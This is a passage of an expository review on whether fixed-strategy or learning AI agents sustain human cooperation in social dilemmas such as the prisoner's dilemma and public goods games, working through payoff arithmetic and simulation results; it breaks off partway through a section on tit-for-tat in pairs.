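# Fixed-strategy and learned AI agents in social dilemmas with people: which sustain human cooperation, and why

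## Social dilemmas, and what it means for a strategy to be fixed or learned

A social dilemma is a situation in which each participant gains by not cooperating, though all are better off if everyone cooperates. In fishing, for example, each boat earns more by catching more, but the stock collapses if every boat does so. *Learning to Resolve Social Dilemmas* (Fatima, Jennings and Wooldridge, 2024), a survey of the field, gives deforestation, traffic, internet congestion and algorithmic pricing as other examples. Researchers have studied social dilemmas for more than half a century, mostly through simple games that people play for small sums of money.

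Artificial agents, programs that choose actions on their own, now take part in some of these situations. A self-driving car that lets another driver merge loses a few seconds but helps traffic flow. Hintze and Adami (2024), in *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, use that example to ask whether such programs could lead people to cooperate more. Their results encourage the view that agents with pre-set strategies fail to keep people cooperating and that agents which learn could do better. Testing that view requires defining its main terms and the games.

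### Two games

The prisoner's dilemma is a two-player social dilemma in which each player either cooperates or defects, without knowing what the other will do. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and learning algorithms play it, using payoffs like these: if both players cooperate, each earns 40 points; if both defect, each earns 25; if only one defects, the defector earns 50 and the cooperator 12. A player earns more by defecting whether the partner cooperates (50 instead of 40) or defects (25 instead of 12). Two players who reason this way therefore earn 25 points each, when they could have had 40.

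The usual notation is T for the temptation to defect against a cooperator (here 50), R for the reward of mutual cooperation (40), P for the punishment of mutual defection (25) and S for the "sucker" payoff of the lone cooperator (12). A prisoner's dilemma has T > R > P > S. Researchers often add the condition 2R > S + T (here 80 > 62), so that two players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other. Fatima and colleagues point out that the game combines two reasons to defect: greed, because T exceeds R, and fear, because P exceeds S. They also count some games with only one of these reasons as dilemmas. In the "stag hunt", for example, a player who expects the partner to cooperate does best by cooperating too, so a trustworthy partner may be enough to secure cooperation. Cooperation is harder in the prisoner's dilemma because a player gains by defecting even when the partner is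 certain to cooperate.

In a public goods game the same conflict arises in a group. Members contribute to a common pot, the experimenter multiplies the contributions, and all members share the result equally, whether or not they contributed. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, gave each of four people 20 tokens and paid every member 0.4 for each token in the pot. A person who contributes g tokens therefore earns

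20 − g + 0.4 × (total contributions of all four).

If all four contribute everything, each earns 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. But if one person keeps all 20 tokens while the other three give everything, that person earns 44 and each contributor earns 24. Free-riding means benefiting from others' contributions while contributing little or nothing. For each token given, the contributor loses a net 0.6 and the other three gain 1.2 between them. In a group of n members with a multiplier r (here 4 and 1.6), a contributed token returns r/n to its owner, and Hintze and Adami show that the dilemma exists for every r between 1 and n.

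Repeating a game can change whether cooperation or defection earns more. The continuation probability, d, is the chance that a repeated game goes on for another round. A pair plays four rounds on average when d is 0.75 and twenty when it is 0.95. Against a partner who cooperates until the first defection and never again afterwards, steady cooperation earns 40 points a round, while defection earns 50 in the first round and 25 in each later round. The expected totals are 40/(1 − d) for cooperating and 50 + 25d/(1 − d) for defecting, so cooperation earns more when d is above 0.4. If mutual cooperation earns each player only 32 points a round, the threshold rises to 0.72.

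People tend to cooperate more when this arithmetic favours cooperation, but they don't follow it exactly. Kasberger and colleagues combined earlier laboratory data with data from new sessions. People still cooperated about 8% of the time with a reward of 32 and a continuation probability of 0.5, where cooperation cannot be in a player's interest. The rate was about 60% with a reward of 40 and a probability of 0.75, and it reached 90% in the most favourable settings.

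Reciprocity relies on the personal threat that if you defect on me, I will defect on you. This threat is much weaker in a group, because a member who stops contributing hurts the other contributors as much as the free-rider. A known last round also weakens it. Purely selfish players would defect in that round, so they would have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

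### How people play

The most common pattern among people is conditional cooperation, or cooperating more when others cooperate more. Fischbacher and Gächter asked 140 students in Zurich how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution, from 0 to 20 tokens, by the other three members of their group. The answers affected how much real money the students earned. About 55% gave more the more others gave, and 23% gave nothing regardless of what the others gave. Another 12% raised their contributions up to a point and then lowered them, and the remaining 10% fitted no type. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 individual observations and found the same broad pattern. Unconditional cooperation was very rare, so an artificial agent that always cooperates behaves as hardly any human player does.

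Conditional cooperation does not sustain a group's cooperation. Contributions in repeated public goods games usually start near half of what people have and then decline. Fischbacher and Gächter's students also played ten rounds in groups that changed each time, and average contributions fell in all six sessions. In Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut's (2026) *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, three people shared a group with one programmed player for ten rounds. People began by giving about 40 to 50 of their 100 tokens and ended at 30 to 40. The fall was larger in Shirado and Christakis's (2020) *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, which placed 16 people in a network where each chose every round whether to pay for a benefit to all of their neighbours. Without any artificial agents, the share who cooperated dropped from 65.1%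 to 36.4% over thirty rounds. Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020), summarising past experiments in *The stability of conditional cooperation*, note that cooperation rarely disappears entirely.

Why it declines is a matter of dispute. Fischbacher and Gächter blame conditional cooperation that is imperfect: on average people match only part of what they expect others to give. If everybody gives 80% of what the group gave last time, an average of 10 tokens becomes 8, then 6.4, then about 5, and no free-rider has to be present for this to happen. (The numbers are only an illustration; real expectations adjust more slowly.)

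Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, argue instead that many people begin confused and gradually learn that contributing loses them money. Ordinary experiments cannot settle the question because they show players both their groupmates' contributions and their own earnings, so Burton-Chellew and Guérin showed the two separately. Among their 616 participants, contributions fell 1.7 percentage points a round faster in groups that saw only their earnings than in groups that saw only what others had contributed. A meta-analysis of 237 public goods games by Burton-Chellew and West, reported in *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment*, supports their view, finding that people defect sooner where it is easier to learn that defection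 pays. But learning alone does not easily explain an experiment by the economist James Andreoni, cited by Fischbacher and Gächter, in which cooperation picked up again after a restart. People who had simply learned that contributing loses them money should not have gone back to it.

People probably withdraw for both reasons, in proportions that vary with what players get to see. The balance matters a good deal for artificial agents. If people withdraw because others disappoint them, a generous agent may slow the decline by example alone. If they withdraw because they learn that cooperating less earns them more, example does little, and the agent has to change which choice earns more.

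### Five strategies with names

In repeated games, a strategy is a rule that assigns an action to each possible history of play. A fixed strategy is set before play begins and does not change during it. Five fixed strategies recur throughout the literature. The definitions below follow Kasberger and colleagues. The last column shows what happens when two players with the same strategy meet and one defects by accident.

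| Strategy | First move | Later moves | Two copies after one accidental defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Both cooperate in the next round |
| Always defect | Defect | Defect | No change: both defect anyway |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate | Copy the partner's last move | They take turns defecting |
| Grim trigger | Cooperate | Cooperate until either player defects, then defect | Both defect for the rest of the game |
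| Win-stay-lose-shift | Cooperate | Cooperate if both made the same move last round, otherwise defect | Both defect once, then cooperate again |

The name win-stay-lose-shift describes the same rule in terms of payoffs. The player repeats a move that earned one of the two higher payoffs and changes after one of the two lower ones. Unlike tit-for-tat and grim trigger, this strategy recovers from mistakes. However, a partner who always defects can exploit it every second round, because it returns to cooperation after each round of mutual defection. In laboratory experiments, people mostly play always defect, tit-for-tat and grim trigger, and rarely play win-stay-lose-shift.

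Always cooperate and always defect are unconditional strategies because they ignore what others do. Tit-for-tat, the standard reciprocal strategy, cooperates or defects depending on whether the partner cooperated earlier. These strategies are all equally fixed, because even though tit-for-tat may change its move every round, it follows the same rule throughout.

### Four kinds of agent

Agents can be divided into four kinds according to whether they respond to other players, whether their rule was written by a programmer or produced by training, and whether they learn during play.

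- An unconditional fixed agent follows a rule that its designer set beforehand and that ignores what others do. One of the programmed players in Mutzner and colleagues' experiment contributed its full endowment every round. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (2026) has a similar figure in a mathematical model of bargaining, the "Samaritan AI", whose proposers make the same high offer forever while the simulated humans around them imitate whoever earns most.
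- A reciprocal fixed agent also follows a rule set beforehand, but its cooperation depends on the earlier cooperation of its partner or group. Tit-for-tat is one. Another of Mutzner and colleagues' programmed players gave whatever the group had given on average in the previous round.
- A pre-trained agent held fixed follows a policy (the usual word for a strategy that comes out of training) which a learning process found before deployment and which no longer changes once the agent meets people.
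- An in-session learner changes its strategy during the interaction in response to what happens.

A single program can belong to two of these kinds at different times. Kasberger and colleagues used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. In the basic version, the program keeps a table of eight numbers, one for each combination of the last round's four possible outcomes and the two possible moves. Each number estimates the long-run payoff from making that move after that outcome. After every round, the program adjusts one of the numbers based on the payoff it just received. It usually makes the move with the higher estimate and sometimes tries a random one. Kasberger and colleagues trained two such programs against each other until neither had changed its preferred moves for 100 million rounds, or until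 they had played a billion rounds. They then stopped all adjustment and recorded 1,000 further rounds. Each program was an in-session learner during training and a fixed pre-trained agent in those last 1,000 rounds.

The table is small enough that a researcher can read the finished strategy directly from it, and some of the programs had learned tit-for-tat. A partner playing against one of these could not tell it from a tit-for-tat program that someone had written, so a learned strategy can behave just like a hand-written one.

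Fatima and colleagues adopt an old definition of learning as any change in behaviour that is due to experience. Read literally, this makes tit-for-tat a learner, because its behaviour changes after its partner defects. The definition suits a survey that covers everything from evolving populations to individual reasoning, but it is too broad for comparing fixed agents with learning ones. For that comparison, an agent should count as learning only if experience changes the rule it uses to choose its moves, not just the moves themselves.

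A neural network can learn a strategy in training that then stays fixed in use. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) trained a network on millions of simulated rounds, then had it recommend to real groups which players should make or break links with one another. After training, its policy was a fixed mapping from the state of the game to the probability of each recommendation. This network used only the current links and the latest round of choices, but one with a built-in memory could respond to everything since the first round and still be fixed.

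McKee and colleagues also hand-wrote a simple rule that copied the pattern in the network's recommendations. The rule depended only on the players' last choices and the round number. It proposed cutting a link between a cooperator and a defector with a probability of 4.8% in the first round and 72.2% in the last. With new groups of people, it supported cooperation about as well as the network had. Learning was therefore useful for discovering the rule, but a few lines of code could then replace the network. Whether this result favors learned strategies over fixed ones depends on which category the copy belongs to. Hand-written rules can also be quite adaptive without training. For example, Shirado and Christakis's bot switches tactics as the group around it changes.

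Language models are the hardest agents to classify as fixed or learned. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) contrast traditional rule-based programs with chatbots built on language models, which adjust their responses to new observations during a conversation. But when a model such as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which researchers have paired with people, plays a game, its weights (the numbers inside the network that training sets) ordinarily stay the same. Its input changes instead, because the record of earlier rounds becomes part of the text from which it produces its next move. Strictly, the model is a pre-trained agent with a fixed strategy that takes in the whole history, though in practice it may act much like a learner.

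Even a Q-learning program updates its table by a procedure that was set beforehand. Someone who knew that procedure, the full history and the random draws could compute every move the program will make. On that view, every program is a fixed rule from history to action, and none counts as an in-session learner.

The narrower distinction that remains useful is whether an agent's response to the same recent events changes because of how its own earlier moves turned out. Tit-for-tat responds to a defection in round 300 exactly as it does in round 3. The hand-written copy of McKee and colleagues' network responds differently late in the game, but the change depends on how far the game has progressed, whatever the results of its earlier moves. A Q-learning program that is still updating may respond to a defection differently because its previous responses led to low payoffs. Whether a language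 model does this is unknown until someone measures it, so it is safer to class each one as pre-trained and held fixed unless there is evidence that it learns within the conversation.

A fixed strategy can therefore still be responsive. Being fixed is also often confused with two other properties. One is whether people believe the agent is a machine, since that belief alone may change how they behave. Mutzner and colleagues controlled for this by presenting identical programmed players as human to some groups and as AI to others. The other is whether the agent has powers that ordinary players lack, such as proposing who should be linked with whom. An experiment that compares an openly artificial agent that always cooperates with a trained agent that has control over the network varies all of these properties at once, so very little can be concluded from it about the effect of learning.

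### Three meanings of "sustaining cooperation"

A group's total contribution can rise without people cooperating any more than before, so the outcome needs to be defined as carefully as the agent. In the easiest sense, an agent sustains cooperation if that total goes up. In the four-person game with 20 tokens each, the total is 32 if everyone gives 8. If an agent that gives 20 replaces one person and the other three still give 8, the total rises to 44, and each of the three earns 29.6 instead of 24.8.

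In a stricter sense, only the people's own contributions count. When Hintze and Adami replaced some simulated players with agents that always cooperate, the overall rate of cooperation rose in proportion to the number of agents, but the remaining players' own probability of cooperating did not change. The total is a good measure if the aim is a well-funded common pot and somebody is willing to pay for the agents' contributions. To measure whether agents change how people act, researchers have to exclude the agents' own contributions.

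The third sense is whether people's cooperation holds up over many rounds or lasts after the agent has gone. An agent might raise contributions in the first rounds without slowing the later decline. Few experiments measure behavior after the game ends. Mutzner and colleagues had participants play a single prisoner's dilemma after the ten group rounds, supposedly with another member of their group. This tests whether habits formed in the group carry over to a new decision, but one choice against a simulated partner is a weak measure of lasting change. Shirado and Christakis report that in groups with a single bot, people came to maintain cooperative conditions "by themselves" as the bot moved to the edge of the network. This suggests that cooperation might last without the bot, but the bot was still present and making suggestions. Testing whether cooperation outlasts an agent requires removing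 the agent and continuing the game.

### The claim as an argument

The argument that fixed agents fail and learning agents could succeed has three premises.

1. In a social dilemma free-riding pays more, whatever the others do, and over time people do what pays.
2. An agent with a pre-set strategy leaves the payoff from free-riding as it was, so people's cooperation declines as it would have without the agent.
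3. An agent that learns can find responses that make cooperation pay, and can keep adjusting them as people change.

The conclusion is that learning agents will sustain human cooperation better than fixed ones.

Hintze and Adami assume in their simulations that people do whatever earns them more. Their simulated players are probabilities of cooperating that multiply over 10,000 generations according to their payoffs, and they concede that emotions, social norms and biases also influence real people. Conditional cooperators seem to be a clear example of people influenced by more than payoffs, because they respond to what others give even when giving costs them money. An agent that sets a good example might lead such people to cooperate without changing their payoffs.

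The idea that a pre-set strategy leaves the payoffs unchanged fits always-cooperate well but tit-for-tat badly, at least in pairs. Tit-for-tat is a fixed rule, but it makes defection less rewarding by answering it with defection. In Hintze and Adami's own simulations, the successful agents copied the cooperation probability of the player they faced, which is also a pre-set rule. Han and colleagues cite an experiment on repeated dilemmas in which "resilient cooperators", players whose behaviour was fixed, stabilised cooperation among more self-interested people. They also cite mathematical models in which a small fraction of agents that always cooperate is enough to stabilise cooperation, although in similar models that benefit depends on how strongly the other players favour strategies that earn more. If real people adapt as the favourable models assume, the idea is doubtful even for agents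 that always cooperate, the ones it describes best.

What an agent learns depends largely on its reward. An agent that learns to increase its own payoff in a game that rewards free-riding may learn to free-ride, while one rewarded for other people's cooperation has a different incentive. Hintze and Adami suggest reinforcement learning as the next step beyond their simulations, so that agents learn to treat others as others have treated them. But that rule is close to tit-for-tat, which anyone can write in one line. Learning is worth the added effort only if it finds a rule that nobody had thought of or follows changes in people's behaviour that a fixed rule would miss.

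## Why agents that always cooperate leave the temptation to free-ride in place

The argument against agents that always cooperate is that they cannot change a person's incentive to free-ride, because someone who stops cooperating still gets all of the agent's help. In the standard public goods game, this follows from simple arithmetic. It is less clear that it holds in other games, or that people follow payoffs as closely as the argument requires.

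### The gain from keeping a token

In Hintze and Adami's version of the public goods game, each player either contributes one token or keeps it. A player has k neighbours, which makes a group of k + 1, and r is the multiplier on the pot. If N of the neighbours contribute, the player earns

r(N + 1)/(k + 1) − 1 by contributing, and

rN/(k + 1) by keeping the token.

A player earns 1 − r/(k + 1) more by keeping the unit than by contributing it. This difference doesn't depend on N, so the temptation is the same however many others contribute.

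When a player has four neighbours and the multiplier is 3, keeping the token earns 0.4 more than contributing it, however many neighbours contribute. If two contribute, the player earns 1.2 by keeping the token and 0.8 by contributing it. If all four contribute, the figures are 2.4 and 2.0. Replacing two defecting neighbours with agents that always contribute therefore makes the player 1.2 tokens richer whether or not the player contributes, but gives the player no reason to contribute. Keeping the token stops being more profitable only when the multiplier reaches 5, the size of the group.

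### Three rules for the agents

Hintze and Adami checked this arithmetic by simulating 1,024 players, who all start with a 0.5 probability of contributing. In every generation, each player takes five turns at the centre of a group of five, and only the central player scores. Each copy a player leaves in the next generation has a 1% chance of drawing a new probability at random. A share ρ of the central player's neighbours are agents. Hintze and Adami compared three rules for these agents by measuring the critical multiplier, the value of r at which the players' own probability of contributing passes one half.

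Under mandated cooperation, every agent always contributes. The critical multiplier stayed at 5 whatever the share of agents, as the arithmetic predicts.

Under owner control, each player also carries a second evolving probability, which sets how often the agents around it contribute. The agents pay their own costs, so each agent that contributes gives the player r/(k + 1) at no cost to the player. As soon as there were any agents, the players evolved to make them contribute, but kept their own tokens at every multiplier below 5. Players contributed about as much as they would have without agents, and the agents' contributions were added to that. The simulations therefore don't support the claim in Michigan State University's press release on the work, *Can AI make society less selfish?*, that this policy made the situation worse. They do show that selfish owners will choose generous agents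 for each other's groups without being forced to, if someone else bears the cost.

The third rule is mimicry, in which each agent contributes with the same probability as the central player. The critical multiplier fell only under this rule.

### What mirroring does to the incentive

The size of the fall follows from the same payoffs. Suppose that, without agents, N_C of the neighbours would contribute and N_D would not, and that a share ρ of both kinds are now mimics. When the central player contributes, only (1 − ρ)N_D neighbours still hold back. When the player keeps the token, only (1 − ρ)N_C still contribute. Contributing pays at least as well as keeping if

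r(k + 1 − (1 − ρ)N_D)/(k + 1) − 1 ≥ r(1 − ρ)N_C/(k + 1).

Since N_C + N_D = k, both numbers disappear and the condition becomes

r ≥ (k + 1)/(1 + ρk).

The denominator has a plain meaning. A player who contributes one token now brings in another ρk tokens from the agents, on average, and gets a share of those as well. For a group of five:

| Share of neighbours that are mimics (ρ) | Lowest multiplier at which contributing pays | Gain from contributing when r = 3 |
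|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | −0.4 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | +0.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | +0.8 |
| 1 | 1 | +2.0 |

With a multiplier of 3, free-riding loses its advantage over contributing once one in six neighbours is a mimic. When every neighbour is a mimic (ρ = 1), there is no dilemma, because the player in effect decides for the whole group. The simulated thresholds were close to this curve.

The mimics are as fixed as the agents that always contribute. The only difference is that their contribution depends on the player's.

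Mimicry would be harder in a real group than in the model, though, where each agent mirrors one central player without error and in the same round. In a group of five, two agents might face three people who make different choices, and each agent can make only one contribution. Suppose each agent gives the average of what the three people give. If a person contributes one more token, each agent adds a third of a token, and the person gets back r(1 + 2/3)/5, or r/3. Contributing therefore pays only if r is at least 3, whereas Hintze and Adami's formula for the same two agents gives 1.67. The three people face the same dilemma as they would in a group of their own. An agent that matches a group average, like one of the programmed players in the experiment by Mutzner and colleagues, is closer to this case than to a mirror.

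A real agent also has to see a choice before it can respond, so the reward for contributing comes a round later, and a contribution in the last round is never rewarded. And the agent has to work out what the person did. In *Can an AI agent make you play nice?*, Adami (2024) points out that people do not announce whether they are cooperators, and that an agent may have to learn to read their behaviour. Learning would then have a smaller role than in the original claim, because the agent would learn to recognise cooperation while its response to cooperation could stay fixed.

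### Games in which other people's choices change the incentive

In the public goods game, the number of other contributors doesn't change how much a player gains by free-riding, because every token adds the same amount to the pot. In many other joint efforts, the value of a contribution depends on how much others have contributed. A dyke that is almost high enough is of little use, and once it is high enough, nobody gains from another row of sandbags.

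Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2022), in *The art of compensation*, studied a game of this sort, the collective-risk dilemma. Six players each hold an endowment of 1 and can give up a tenth of it. If at least M of them contribute, all keep what they have left. If fewer do, there is a 90% chance that everyone loses everything. If M is 3, a player who knows that exactly two others will contribute should contribute too, since that raises the expected payoff from 0.1 to 0.9. In every other case the contribution is wasted, because the group is already safe or will miss the target anyway.

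In this game, an agent that always contributes changes the temptation to free-ride, and increases it when the target is low. Terrucha and colleagues put agents with a fixed probability of contributing into groups with simulated players who copy whoever earns more. With a target of three, three agents that always contribute meet it on their own, and the adaptive players mostly stopped contributing. With three agents that never contribute, the group can meet the target only if all three remaining players contribute, and they cooperated more when the risk was high. Terrucha and colleagues use the term "compensation" for the way adaptive players contribute less when the agents contribute more, and vice versa.

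When the target was five contributors out of six, generous agents raised cooperation among the adaptive players, an exception to the pattern of compensation. If three agents always contribute, the other three players need only two contributors among them. That target is much easier to reach, but it still depends on what the players do.

Groups can therefore avoid the disaster in two ways. With a target of three, more than 90% of groups succeeded when three agents always contributed, and more than 90% also succeeded at high risk when the agents contributed little and the adaptive players made up for it. Either works if the only goal is to avoid the disaster, but in the first case the adaptive players learned to free-ride rather than cooperate. Terrucha and colleagues also cite a delegation experiment in which groups of three people and three agents succeeded no more often than groups of six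 people, though the people in the mixed groups earned more on average, as would be expected if the agents made up for people contributing less.

Guo, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Facilitating Cooperation in Human-Agent Hybrid Populations through Autonomous Agents*, make the dependence on the game explicit for pairs. They mix people, who adapt, with agents that cooperate at a fixed rate, and let everyone meet at random for single rounds. Let x be the share of all possible partners, people and agents together, who cooperate. In the usual notation for the payoffs, a person who cooperates rather than defects gains

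x(R − T) + (1 − x)(S − P).

Adding cooperative agents only raises x, the chance of meeting a cooperator. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns more against both cooperators and defectors, so no value of x can make cooperation the more rewarding choice. The agents can, however, change the size of the temptation. With payoffs of 50, 40, 25 and 12 points, defecting gains 10 points against a cooperator and 13 against a defector, so cooperative agents reduce the temptation slightly. With the payoffs that Guo and colleagues use (T = 1.3, R = 1, P = 0, S = −0.2), defecting gains 0.3 against a cooperator and 0.2 against a defector, so the agents increase it. In both cases, people who respond only to payoffs end up defecting, and the agents affect only how quickly they do so.

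The stag hunt is different because a person does best by cooperating with a cooperative partner. With R = 1, T = 0.6, P = 0 and S = −0.2, cooperating gives the higher payoff once more than a third of partners cooperate. Having one always-cooperating agent for every two people guarantees this, so the whole population moves to cooperation from any starting point.

In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift. Each would rather the other shovelled, but would sooner shovel alone than stay stuck, so T > R > S > P. With T = 1.2, R = 1, S = 0.5 and P = 0, people left to themselves settle at about 71% cooperation. When agents are added, people again compensate for what the agents do. Agents that always cooperate lower people's cooperation rate, and with more than 2.5 of them per person, nobody else cooperates. Agents that always defect raise it, and two of them for every five people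 are enough to make every person cooperate.

In the linear public goods game, an agent that always cooperates leaves the incentive to free-ride exactly as it was. This is also roughly true in the prisoner's dilemma. Whether it is true of traffic or a fishery depends on how the benefit grows as more people cooperate.

### When people copy the agents

Agents could also influence people by example, without changing anyone's incentives. Guo and colleagues examined this by changing how people adapt. In the results above, a strategy spreads among people according to its payoff, and people cannot copy agents. In a second version, each person compares payoffs with a randomly chosen partner, who may be an agent, and may adopt that partner's strategy. A parameter K sets how strongly the difference in payoffs affects whether they do. When K is large, people almost always copy a partner who earned more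 and almost never copy one who earned less. When K is small, they copy nearly at random.

With K at 100, the agents again hardly changed human cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. People could now copy the agents, but this did not help because the agents visibly earned less than the defectors around them. With K at 1, agents that cooperated 90% of the time raised human cooperation, and adding more agents raised it further. People who copy almost at random pick up whatever behavior is common, and agents that never change strategy keep cooperation common.

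Si, He and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative bots exhibit nuanced effects on cooperation across strategic frameworks*, found the same division in their prisoner's dilemma simulations. When everybody could meet everybody, cooperative bots helped if people paid little attention to payoffs and made no difference if they paid close attention. The incentive argument therefore depends on how closely people follow payoffs.

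Si and colleagues also placed 100,000 players on a grid, each with eight neighbours. Cooperators on a grid can survive without help by forming clusters in which they mostly meet each other. Where the temptation to defect was mild enough for these clusters to last, adding cooperative bots reduced cooperation among the other players. This is probably because a defector beside a bot can keep exploiting it, and so continues to look successful to its neighbours. Where the temptation was too strong for clusters, the bots helped a little, but cooperation among the other players stayed under 10% even when half the population were bots. The harm also depended on how the model handled players' choices and payoffs. Bots reduced cooperation when players either cooperated or defected outright, and when players had a probability of cooperating and were scored on the average payoff it would produce. When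 players had a probability but were scored on the move they actually made, the bots increased cooperation.

Guo and colleagues report that cooperative agents promoted cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma on a grid. This may be compatible with Si and colleagues' seemingly contrary result, because Guo and colleagues used a temptation well above the level at which clusters broke down in Si and colleagues' simulations. Position also mattered in a network where a few members have very many links. Ten agents on the best-connected spots clearly raised cooperation, while ten placed at random did almost nothing.

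### Fixed agents that treat people differently

If unconditional generosity is the problem, agents with fixed strategies should do better when they choose whom to help. Models of reputation test this most directly. *Artificial Agents Facilitate Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity* (Pires and Santos, 2024) simulates a population of 100 in which one player at a time can pay a cost c to give another a benefit b. Others see what happened and label the donor good or bad, and everyone learns the label. A player can always help, never help, or help only those labelled good. Adaptive players copy the strategies of more successful players, while the agents never change theirs.

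When b was only twice c, the adaptive players on their own mostly refused to help. Adding four or five agents that helped only recipients in good standing was enough to produce widespread cooperation under two of the rules for assigning labels. Under one rule, a donor earns a bad label only by refusing to help a good recipient. Under the other, helping a bad recipient also earns a bad label. The measure of cooperation includes the agents' own acts, but so few agents cannot account for such a large rise. When b was barely above c, widespread cooperation required about fifteen of these agents.

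In the same model, agents that always helped left cooperation among the adaptive players about the same, because players who never helped took the agents' help and gave nothing back. Both kinds of agent are hard-coded and do not learn, so a fixed strategy cannot explain why only the discriminating agents succeed. They differ because discriminating agents stop helping players with a bad label. When Pires and Santos prevented the adaptive players from copying the agents, the effect was weaker but had the same pattern, so it does not depend on imitation alone.

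How well discriminating agents work depends on how labels are assigned and read. Under a rule that gives a good label only for helping good recipients, the agents raised cooperation sharply only if everyone regarded them as good whatever they did. Frequent mistakes in assigning or reading labels also removed much of the benefit. Disagreements also multiply when people form private opinions of each other. If Ann refuses to help Bob because she thinks badly of him, Carl, who thinks well of Bob, will now think badly of Ann. *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity* (Pires and Santos, 2025) modelled this situation with a single fixed agent. Even when people had only a small fraction of their interactions with the agent, it promoted cooperation under most of the labelling rules tested, partly because its conduct brought their opinions of each other closer together.

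Agents can also discriminate without reputations, by answering each neighbour directly. Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026), in *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, scattered agents over a network in which each member has k neighbours and people copy successful people but never the agents. Their agents treat each neighbour much as tit-for-tat would. When b/c is below k, cooperation cannot prevail without agents. It becomes the more common choice in the long run once the agents' share of the network exceeds

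(ck/b − 1)/(k − 1).

With four neighbours and a benefit of twice the cost, that share is one third of the network. Agents that neither give nor take also help, because they keep cooperators and defectors apart, but they must make up two thirds of the network. Fu and colleagues do not work out the case of agents that always cooperate, but their general formula covers it. Substituting the payoffs that such agents give their neighbours makes the term that multiplies the agents' share exactly zero, so no number of these agents can raise cooperation above one half. The same cancellation occurs in the public goods game, although the two models are quite different.

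Each added mimic makes Hintze and Adami's players cooperate more readily. In Fu and colleagues' network, cooperation peaks when agents make up a certain share of the population, between 40% and 50% in their main simulations. Agents added beyond that share separate the cooperators from each other and leave defectors with fewer cooperative people to copy. The formula also assumes that payoffs only slightly influence whom people copy. This makes the mathematics tractable but may not hold for people playing for real money.

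*Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* compares unconditional with discriminating agents in a bargaining game, so it bears on social dilemmas only by analogy. A proposer offers either 50% or 10% of a sum, and a receiver either accepts both offers or accepts only the higher one. If the receiver rejects, neither gets anything. There are 100 simulated people in each role. When they copied each other strictly by payoff, AI proposers that always offered half had no effect, no matter how many there were. Receivers who would accept 10% earned as much from them as receivers who insisted on half, so these agents gave nobody a reason to insist. AI proposers that offered half only to receivers who insisted on it, and 10% to the rest, made insisting more profitable. About eight of them brought both populations to fair offers.

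AI receivers that rejected every low offer also worked, although it took about 58 of them. The model classes these receivers as unconditional because their standard never changes. But their response depends on the offer, and a proposer who offers too little gets nothing. By the definitions used here they are both fixed and responsive, so it is not surprising that they succeeded where the generous proposers failed.

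The unconditional agents did better than the discriminating proposers in one comparison, but it was uneven. Across a wide range of payoffs, agent numbers and strengths of imitation, the unconditional agents led to nearly complete fairness in about 88% of cases, against about 50% for the discriminating proposers. The 88% comes from mixtures of generous proposers with up to 100 strict receivers, while the discriminating proposers worked alone. In the model, the discriminating proposers also knew in advance what each receiver would accept, an advantage that no real agent has.

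In these models, then, the temptation to free-ride remains because the agents cooperate unconditionally, not because their strategy is fixed. Terrucha and colleagues kept their agents fixed because companies want to guarantee what a product will do, and a product that keeps learning in use can be costly or dangerous. A fixed rule that answers cooperation with cooperation offers that guarantee and still changes people's incentives.

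### What a model of payoff imitators leaves out

All of these results come from simulated people who copy more successful players, with varying precision. Real people often don't copy this way, and conditional cooperators may follow an agent's example even when the temptation to free-ride has not changed.

In the earlier example, four people ignore their earnings and each give 80% of the group's average in the previous round, so their contributions shrink towards zero. Suppose an agent that always gives its full 20 tokens replaces one of them. If the other three start at 10, they stay there, because the group average is 12.5 and 80% of that is 10. If they start lower, they climb towards 10. If the agent instead matches the group's previous average, the average falls by 15% a round rather than 20%, and still ends near zero.

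Which agent better sustains cooperation depends on how people decide what to contribute. The responsive agent succeeds with people who follow payoffs, and the unconditional one fails. When people follow each other instead, the unconditional agent keeps contributions up, while the responsive one reduces its own as theirs fall. Real groups probably contain both sorts of people, and many individuals who are a bit of each, so we can't determine which agent is better from a model that assumes only one sort.

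The models and experiments also cover different timescales. Hintze and Adami's simulated players have 10,000 generations to discover that free-riding benefits them, while people in an experiment may have ten rounds. An agent's good example could encourage cooperation during a short experiment but fail to sustain it over years. People might also need longer than the experiment lasts to notice that a responsive agent has made cooperation benefit them. Han and colleagues list connecting short experiments with long-run models among the field's main open problems, along with understanding what people expect from a machine. These models mostly leave out such expectations because their simulated people treat agents and humans alike.

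## Fixed strategies that work with one person: reciprocity in pairs

An agent that mirrors people's choices is much less effective in a group than with a single partner, where its retaliation affects only the person who defected. Tit-for-tat in pairs is therefore the strongest counterexample to the claim that agents with fixed strategies can't sustain cooperation.

### The best reply to tit-for-tat

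Suppose a prisoner's dilemma pays T = 37, R = 30, P = 17 and S = 0, the payoffs that Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, used to pair people with a language model. A tit-for-tat partner's next move depends only on what the person did last. The person's best plan is therefore one of three: always cooperate, always defect, or alternate, starting with a defection. If d is the continuation probability, the expected totals are

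- 30/(1 − d) for always cooperating,
- 37 + 17d/(1 − d) for always defecting,
- 37/(1 − d²) for alternating, which earns 37 and 0 by turns.

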